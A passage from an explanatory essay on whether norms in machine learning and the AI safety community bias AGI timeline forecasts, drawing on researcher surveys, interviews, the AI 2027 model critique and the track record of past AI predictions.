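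The large errors don't all favour one side. Respondents underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues thought automation could transform society this century, which is roughly what Krakovna's account predicts. They also overestimated belief in scaling by 30 points, the largest error in the survey. A norm against optimism should have made believers in scaling seem rarer than they were, but respondents guessed nearly three times the actual number. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues thought most of the field's research was dubious. Michael and colleagues suggest that people critical of the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public, which is close to what Taylor claimed. They also raise the possibility that social media amplifies people who are already prominent, as the builders of very large models were in the spring of 2022.

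The sample leans toward Americans, senior academics and Twitter users. One of the survey's organisers wrote in *Survey of NLP Researchers* that it also didn't target AGI timelines, so someone could have called AGI a priority while expecting it in 2090. Michael and colleagues warn that the answers probably lie between sincere belief and signalling, because people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to. They think the comparison between answers and guesses is still valid, since this problem should affect both.

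In a result that bears directly on the fear Krakovna described, 30% of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half from their peak, and 62% expected one within 30 years. So researchers in 2022 still remembered earlier collapses, or had at least heard stories about them.

### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The invitation didn't mention AI safety. Gates described a system that could perhaps replace humans in all current jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists, and asked whether it would ever exist and, if so, when.

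According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 75% of the 97 researchers interviewed said at some point that AGI would happen. Of those, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% a date 50 to 200 years away, 18% a later date, and 28% a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.) So only about 23 of the 97 mentioned a date within 50 years. Twenty-two percent said AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see it coming from the current state of AI.

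These answers are much later than the ones AI Impacts collected that summer from authors at the same two conferences, who as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 38 years. The interviewer's question was looser than the questionnaire's, and wording affects such answers enough that it could easily account for the gap. The gap therefore doesn't show that people become more cautious when they have to say a date aloud to a stranger.

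Interviewees who named nearer dates tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers. If early dates had been disreputable in 2022, one would expect them mainly from marginal researchers with little reputation to lose. The groups were small, and success might itself make a person bolder, but short timelines were at least not confined to the fringe. None of the dozen or so interviewees who worked on language gave a date within 50 years, though a language model changed the discussion nine months later.

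Gates's team also recorded what 41 interviewees would change about how other researchers see AI. Thirteen wanted colleagues to have better opinions about AGI, thirteen thought AI was overhyped, and eighteen wanted more concern for ethics or safety.

Indifference explains much of the silence about AGI without any norm, since researchers who have no view on AGI have none to hide. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates says that most people in the conference sample hadn't thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation, which suggests that they were forming their opinions as they spoke. But this silence can perpetuate itself, because new students notice that nobody mentions AGI and don't mention it either.

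The interviews can't test whether the winters themselves made people cautious, because the average interviewee was about 31 and was born after the second winter began. Gates also recalled that usually under 5% of the conference authors responded, and thought this skewed the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work. If embarrassment about AGI does stop people from discussing it, sociable volunteers are probably the least affected.

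### From eye-rolling to the main stage

Some people who worked on AGI before it was fashionable remember being ridiculed. The term comes from outside the mainstream. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, and a few years later Shane Legg suggested it again to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book about building thinking machines. Goertzel and others started a separate AGI conference in 2008, which they would probably not have needed if the established conferences had welcomed the subject.

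Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you "on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 he and his colleagues met an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences. Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that when OpenAI launched in 2015, an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory was messaging reporters to say that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI.

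Both men look better if they were right while everyone laughed at them, so we should discount their accounts somewhat. But Markoff's 2005 report supports them, as do public statements by prominent researchers. In 2015, Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. There is fairly good evidence that AGI was an embarrassing topic from about 2000 to 2015.

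By 2024 researchers were arguing about AGI at the main machine-learning conferences. ICLR, one of the three largest, hosted a workshop that year called *How Far Are We From AGI?* That summer ICML accepted two contrasting position papers on the subject. Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels for measuring progress toward AGI, while Altmeyer and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked researchers to stop making unscientific claims about it.

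Researchers sometimes find that a language model's internal numbers correlate with facts about the world, such as the locations of cities, and treat this as a sign of human-like understanding. Altmeyer and colleagues at Delft found similar patterns in much simpler systems that nobody would call intelligent, including random projections and standard statistical methods. They concluded that such patterns can't count as evidence of AGI, and they appealed to academic integrity in how researchers present their results. This appeal does attach some disgrace to drawing bad inferences about AGI, but a researcher who forecast AGI for 2030 from trends in computing power would not have broken the rule they proposed.

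A 2025 position paper by a group from industry, policy and academia went further and objected to AGI as a goal. As one of its writers describes in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, the paper set out six "traps", ways in which an emphasis on AGI hinders sound and useful research. It recommended more specific and more varied goals, with more people involved in choosing them. The essay adds that 77% of respondents to the AAAI poll preferred prioritising AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Like the poll's result on scaling, this isn't evidence of long timelines, since a person who expected AGI next year might have an especially strong reason to choose that answer.

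Papers like these suggest that AGI had become respectable enough to influence what researchers work on. They would have had little purpose in 2010, because researchers don't write conference papers arguing against a goal that everyone already dismisses. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* also implies this influence when it describes AGI as an explicit or implicit goal for many AI researchers.

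More recent evidence also suggests that expecting AGI soon is not disreputable. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, gave an invited talk at NeurIPS in December 2025 with "superintelligence" in its title. In the small Cybernews poll, about two-thirds expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California, San Diego, including the machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, which argued that AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. This is a stronger claim than that AGI will arrive soon, and its publication in *Nature* makes it hard to believe that the weaker claim is still disreputable across the field.

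We know much less about junior researchers. Companies recruit openly for AGI work, and Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, but university hiring committees may view such work differently. Nobody seems to have published data on whether reviewers mark down papers that assume AGI is near, or whether departments pass over candidates who say it is. The field is also large enough for customs to vary between groups. At NeurIPS in 2024, an attendee asked people in the conference hall what AGI stood for, and only 24 of the 38 who answered knew.

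### Too soon, or too vague?

Researchers who refuse to discuss AGI often say that the term has no definite meaning, an objection that has nothing to do with dates. This can be a good scientific objection, but it can also be a polite way to avoid sounding like a science-fiction fan, since it ends the conversation before they have to defend a forecast.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour. Someone who really objects to the word "AGI" should dislike "AGI is a century away" as much as "AGI is five years away", but should be willing to discuss an early date for a precisely described milestone. Someone who finds early dates disreputable should be comfortable with the claim that AGI is a century away, but uncomfortable discussing an early date for the milestone.

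LeCun behaves like the first kind of person. In December 2025 he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human abilities are themselves specialised, and Hassabis publicly told him he was wrong. But LeCun is willing to give a date for AI that matches humans. Marcus has also engaged with a more exact version of the idea. In October 2025 he joined Bengio and many others on a paper that defined AGI as matching the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, divided those abilities into ten areas, and scored GPT-5 at a little under 60% overall. A critic who objected only to vagueness could use a definition like that, or at least say what was wrong with it.

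The metasurvey has the best evidence on how many people each objection describes, although it is from 2022. Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined because any definition would have annoyed somebody, and told respondents to use the word as they thought the community should. Respondents could avoid taking a side by calling a question ill-posed, saying they didn't know enough, or declining to answer. On every question, fewer than 20% did any of these, so at least four in five took a position on AGI even though the term was undefined.

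A sizeable group, 23% of respondents, agreed that automation could plausibly bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century but disagreed that AGI should be a priority for their field. Some of them may have thought that narrow AI would be enough to cause such changes. Others may have expected something that an enthusiast would call AGI but not wanted to use the term themselves.

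## Do the frontier laboratories and the AI safety community discourage long timelines?

Critics of the frontier laboratories and the AI safety community say that people there treat long timelines as naive, whereas machine-learning researchers used to scoff at people who expected AGI soon.

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay on his scepticism about catastrophe from AI. He argued that the people who work on AI risk are those who found the case for it persuasive, so their agreement is poor evidence for it. He also argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time, some of it paid, producing arguments about AGI, while no comparable group had put the same effort into counterarguments. If so, a newcomer who reads everything available will find more good arguments on one side, even if that side is wrong.

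A harsher post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. It described the people who expect AGI sooner as insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed to even fairly gentle criticism. To the poster, they seemed like "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other".

One commenter on Sempere's argument agreed that selection pushes the safety community towards short timelines, but thought that the fear of sounding like a crackpot pushes the rest of the world towards long ones, probably more strongly. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Sempere's argument, which is about the safety community. Another replied that academics win praise for showing what current models can't do, and that the hours people spend on such work matter more than whether they form a community. This is a fair point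 about effort, but a paper on one weakness of current models doesn't amount to an argument that AGI is decades away.

The Forum post met only mild hostility for its dissent. The replies were mostly about benchmarks and growth rates, and a fellow sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Someone else called the poster's list of benchmark scores "somewhat disingenuous" because it gave 0.0% for two models that had scored slightly higher. The poster, who had copied the figures from an earlier announcement, found the word hostile.

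Sempere's argument also differs from the Forum post in that it describes selection, while the post alleges a norm. Selection could make a community nearly unanimous even if its members welcomed dissent.

### How a median can shorten when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 10% of computer science students expect AGI within ten years, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to take a job in AI safety. Their share of the new recruits will be

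$$\frac{0.1 \times 10}{0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 53\%$$

So a view held by one student in ten becomes the majority view among recruits, although nobody has put pressure on anyone.

Departures can add to the effect. In a hypothetical group of nine, the two people who expect AGI latest move to other fields, where their work seems more useful, and four people with short timelines join.

| | Year each member expects AGI | Group median |
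|---|---|---|
| Before | 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060 | 2040 |
| After | 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2045, 2050 | 2035 |

The median has moved five years earlier, and a journalist who polled the group twice might report that experts had revised their forecasts.

Selection can also hide real changes of mind. A member who moves from 2040 to 2032 stays, and the next poll records the change, but one who moves from 2040 to 2070 may leave before that poll. Over several years, members would seem to revise their forecasts only towards earlier dates.

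The group may still be right, and correcting for selection can also lead to errors. In 2021, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of about 2060. He recalls in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that he was then applying a rule of thumb that people interested in AI and AI safety are biased or selected towards short timelines. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two major benchmarks, and his median moved to about 2050. By January 2024 it was 2038. He had good reason to discount the community's agreement, but doing so didn't help him estimate how fast the technology would improve.

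### Whom people defer to

People also adopt timelines from one another after they join. In the textbook version of an information cascade, people announce a view in turn, and each has some private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. If the first two say "soon", the third says "soon" too, even if her own evidence points to "late", because the two earlier opinions outweigh it. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their announcements add no new evidence.

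If early and late were equally likely to start with, the chance that such a cascade is wrong is

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} \approx 31\%$$

The chance that the group is wrong stays at 31% whether three people agree or a hundred do. If 101 people had each reported only their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people in the safety community who reported timelines had formed their own view. He thought they were updating on each other's views as if these were independent, when all of them came from perhaps ten people. He worried that this made the community overconfident.

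That October, Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 people answered. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky had highly correlated views, so Clarke and McCaffary also counted them as one cluster. Respondents deferred to the AI Impacts surveys less than Clarke had expected.

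This fits his suspicion fairly well, but the sample was small and self-selected. The number who claimed to rely on their own reasoning is particularly doubtful, because having your own view is more impressive than borrowing one. One reader commented that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers had largely shaped their view even when they thought it was their own.

A dispute over one sentence on the 80,000 Hours website shows another way insiders' impressions can spread. The sentence said that many experts "now" thought current methods could plausibly lead to transformative AI. A reviewer objected that "now" implied a growing number and asked for evidence. Someone at Anthropic insisted that the number was growing, and the sentence stayed without a source. The writer later said he had also relied on surveys and conversations with many other people, and should probably have added a footnote. The reviewer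 thought the claim was probably right anyway, but readers who took it as evidence about experts in general were partly relying on the impressions of people close to the community.

### Does deference make timelines longer?

Kokotajlo agreed that information cascades were a big problem, but thought they made timelines longer, at least in his own community. His evidence included a poll attached to his LessWrong post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times more powerful in 2016, and to estimate the chance that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020. People's "inside views", reached by their own reasoning, implied notably shorter timelines than their "all things considered" views, which also accounted for what others thought.

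The poll is weaker evidence than it sounds because it asked for a probability in an imaginary world, not a date, though the two are related. Cotra's model, whose median was about 2050, implied an answer of about 50%, and Kokotajlo estimated that someone who answered 80% should have a median of about 2040.

A bigger problem is that he defined the inside view as leaving out unknown unknowns and biases as well as disagreement from peers. His own answer was 99% on the inside view and 90% overall. He could have got from one to the other without deferring to anybody, by allowing an 18% chance that his reasoning was worthless and the true probability was 50%:

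$$0.82 \times 0.99 + 0.18 \times 0.5 \approx 0.90$$

Anyone who starts at 99% can hardly move towards shorter timelines, so any caution will look like a pull towards longer ones.

The respondents were also unusual. Kokotajlo had expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50% and was surprised that everyone in the poll agreed with him. He later talked to people who would have answered below 80%. The poll came at the end of his long argument for a high number, which included his own answer, so the people who responded may have been those the argument had convinced.

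He also said that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet in public because they feared that explaining their reasons would help someone build AGI. He added that the broader public considered short timelines crazier. This suggests that the community's published timelines in 2021 were longer than its private ones, but it doesn't show which timelines members respected among themselves.

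A critic in the same discussion objected to Kokotajlo calling timelines of more than 20 years "long", because it suggested a consensus that surveys of experts contradicted. Kokotajlo answered that he wasn't claiming a consensus, and offered to use numbers instead. But he also said that "everyone who I deem to be reasonable fits within a certain range". He may have judged them reasonable because of their arguments, but if he judged them partly by their timelines, their agreement was guaranteed.

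Deference should pull people towards the views of whoever they listen to, so it can lengthen or shorten timelines depending on where they start. If someone's own estimate is 2030 and she gives a quarter of the weight to a group that says 2040, she will say 2032 or 2033. If her own estimate is 2050, the same weighting will lead her to say 2047 or 2048. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029, far earlier than that of Cotra, whom others deferred to most, so it isn't surprising that deference seemed to him to lengthen timelines.

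Later estimates by the two *AI 2027* forecasters fit this explanation. In mid-2024 Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In August 2026 Kokotajlo had an estimate that the speed-up from AI coding tools was doubling every 3.6 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that he used 5 months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

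Even so, a community whose members mostly defer to one another can end up far from outside opinion. One reader of Ord's essay for Forethought gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, and said that deferring to other experts didn't lengthen their timeline by much. The effect of deferring depends a good deal on which experts the reader had in mind.

### A critic finds a bug

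How the community treats critics of its best-known forecast is a more direct test of its norms. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The model predicted when AI would be able to do all of a leading AI company's coding. One version extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, which the research group METR measures by how long the task takes humans.

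The *AI 2027* forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, titotal showed, an infinite number of doublings would fit into

$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

So the curve reaches infinity in under four years, whatever AI can do at the start. A Reddit user set the starting point to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the model's most likely date was still 2026. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, and their predictions ranged from less than a year away to never.

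AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that an AI much more capable than people could do any task a person can do, however long it takes the person, so the measure must eventually reach infinity. They admit that their reasoning was underdeveloped when they published, but say they should have given such curves more weight. They also argue that the only alternative to an imperfect model is intuition.

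But they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the main one, a bug in the code, made the model's median nine months later. After they also made corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own, the median under Lifland's settings had moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to 30%. The corrections also contributed to Lifland moving his overall median for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

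Some readers disliked the critique's tone. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad" in its title, and commenters argued about whether his complaint was fair. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on LessWrong, called the critique "phenomenal".

This is strong evidence that the community isn't closed to criticism, even when it is blunt. People in the community also paid for such an argument in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave a first prize in an essay contest to a piece arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. But titotal writes under a pseudonym and works in another field. A junior researcher who criticised people she hoped would hire her would be taking a much bigger risk, and titotal's reception can't show how she would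 be treated.

A preference for early dates could also affect which errors survive until publication, because people check a surprising result more carefully than a welcome one. The errors in the *AI 2027* model mostly made its dates too early. AI Futures Project cites an older model by Tom Davidson that had the opposite problem. Fixing some of its key parameters moved the median from around 2040 to around 2030. A fair test would need a list of errors from many models.

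### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, has published revisions to its forecasts towards both shorter and longer timelines. It forecasts AGI, which it defines by comparison with top human experts, and an earlier milestone called the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

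| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

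(All the dates are medians. The AGI dates for April 2026 come from subtracting the reported shift of about a year and a half.)

When several newspapers covered the later dates in January 2026, AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than expected. The August update moved them slightly earlier again. Some news items in October 2026 still mention only the move to later dates.

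The organisation announced and explained its 2025 changes, which it is unlikely to have done if moving to a later date were shameful in this community. However, both men stayed well within the range that Toner called short. Their revisions show that someone can move from 2028 to 2030 without embarrassment, but not how the community would treat a colleague who moved to 2060.

The August forecasts also include more doubt than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after April 2030. Lifland gives the same chance that it arrives after October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead that it arrives after January 2050. All three assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. So a member of the team can publish a substantial chance of a very long wait, at least alongside a fairly early median.

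### Long timelines inside the laboratories

There is less evidence about the laboratories. Selection probably affects timelines there too, along with the financial incentives of staff who own shares. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. He may have adopted his colleagues' views, learned something from them, or responded to the release of ChatGPT that November.

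Opinions inside the laboratories then influence forecasts outside them. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to the views of company researchers they respect who expect automated AI research even sooner than they do. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, since if nobody at the companies thought the Automated Coder could arrive by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could. They add that many other researchers have longer timelines, so the early forecasts don't count for much.

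Staff enthusiasm can also enter a forecast through a measurement. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the estimated speed-up from AI coding tools rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore went from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, which means it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was above the trend. They think employees probably exaggerate, but that this needn't affect the growth rate. If everyone overstates the gain by the same factor $k$, then

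$$\frac{k \times 3}{k \times 0.25} = 12$$

and the exaggeration cancels out. It doesn't cancel if employees have become more excited over those seven months, which is quite possible at a company whose products were improving so quickly. METR's own study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought that figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

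At least one laboratory employee has argued publicly for long timelines. Ted Sanders of OpenAI co-wrote a 2023 paper that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Kokotajlo, whose timeline was shorter, recalls strongly disagreeing with Sanders about how much computing power such an AI would need, in an exchange that he, at least, found productive and pleasant.

The best evidence would come from current staff who expect AGI in 2045 or later and can describe what happens when they say so at work. The evidence on this question includes no such first-hand account from 2025 or 2026. There may still be many such employees who don't speak publicly because they have no urgent warning to give.

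## Have past AI forecasts erred early or late?

If a community's norms favoured early dates, one would expect its forecasts to be repeatedly too early. People who distrust short timelines often say that AI forecasts always have been, and their best-known examples come from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders.

### What Simon and Minsky wrote

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1960, five years before the date people usually give, he predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but in 1980 they could do very little of that work.

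Minsky's forecasts were less exact. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in January 2016, before machines had done so. His 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* predicted that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

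The mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to be transforming science by 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His 1970 date was 24 years away, slightly further than the 20 years he guessed in 1959.

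Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read many of these predictions in their original context and concluded that people often exaggerate how extreme they were (Muehlhauser 2016). In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the journalist also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

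Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had anything like AGI in mind, since Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence helps Simon only a little, because people can keep a comparative advantage in a job that machines can do if the machines are worth even more in other jobs. Simon's claim about the machines' abilities was still wrong.

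### Were they typical?

Most early AI papers did not forecast any dates. Muehlhauser suggests that many of the field's first scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. If so, the published forecasts would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field is more informative, because it also recorded the sceptics' views. Of these respondents, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. So Simon's twenty years was a minority view, at least by then. But the 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly three-fifths of the respondents, including the median one, named a period that ended without human-level AI.

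Experts then mostly stopped discussing the subject. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. One search found only three forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive that were published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. A norm against early dates could have kept researchers from publishing forecasts, but so could genuine discouragement, and we can't check the accuracy of forecasts they kept to themselves.

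### Always about twenty years away

The largest collection of old predictions comes from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyses them. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance.

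The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the cynical explanation that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during her current career.

They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over 50 years, a ten-year window would contain 20% of them, so the result barely supports the theory.

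The paper became better known for another result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. This was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster:

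| Forecaster | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, which fits the suspicion about the specialists in the 2012 and 2013 poll. But Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a cleaned-up version came from three groups: a few early AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through machine-learning circles might have found quite different predictions.

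Forecasters who always say AGI is 20 years away would also err in both directions, even if their motives never changed. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of "20 years" made in 1975 was 40 years too early, and one made in 2025 was ten years too late.

### The 2016 milestones

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and it repeated the questions in 2022. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compares both sets of answers with what had happened. The table lists the 16 milestones that AI had reached by 2023 or that the 2016 respondents had expected by the end of 2022. AI had reached none of the other 16, which the respondents had expected in 2023 or later.

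| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
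| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Do telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
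| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |

The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count, it was too early on six milestones and too late on six. Levermore (2023) graded the same forecasts separately, a little more strictly, and estimated that the group had expected about nine milestones to happen by then, compared with the ten that did. The group had given eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of happening by then, and four of those did.

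Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ that forecasters gave to an event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The group's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The score would have been 0.24 if the group had expected everything 1.2 times sooner, and 0.25 if it had expected everything to take 1.2 times longer, so Levermore found no sign that the forecasts leaned early or late.

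The group was much better at guessing how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored

$$\frac{10}{32} \times \frac{22}{32} \approx 0.21$$

which is no worse. (Levermore's method rounded the group's probabilities down, so its real score was probably a bit better.)

The 2022 group did badly, with nine milestones coming sooner than it expected. It had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when the group was surveyed. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the group expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, and the group had expected those to take between four and ten years. Alexander adds that no milestone came later than expected, but none could have by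 the time he was writing in 2023, because the group's earliest expected date was 2024.

The norms of machine learning probably didn't change enough in six years to turn an unbiased community into a very cautious one. Alexander's explanation is that researchers tend to give whatever number of years sounds reasonable. If "about six years" expresses respect for a hard problem, people will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away. The same habit gave accurate forecasts in 2016 and poor ones in 2022 because progress had sped up in between.

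Grading after only six years also missed some of the 2016 group's errors. The group expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051. Nobody could have marked this wrong in 2023. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models, given a great deal of computing time, had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top human score was 90. If that result holds up, the forecast was about 25 years too late.

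Other forecasters' errors seem to have changed direction at around the same time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that language model progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

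### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
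|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Scores reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

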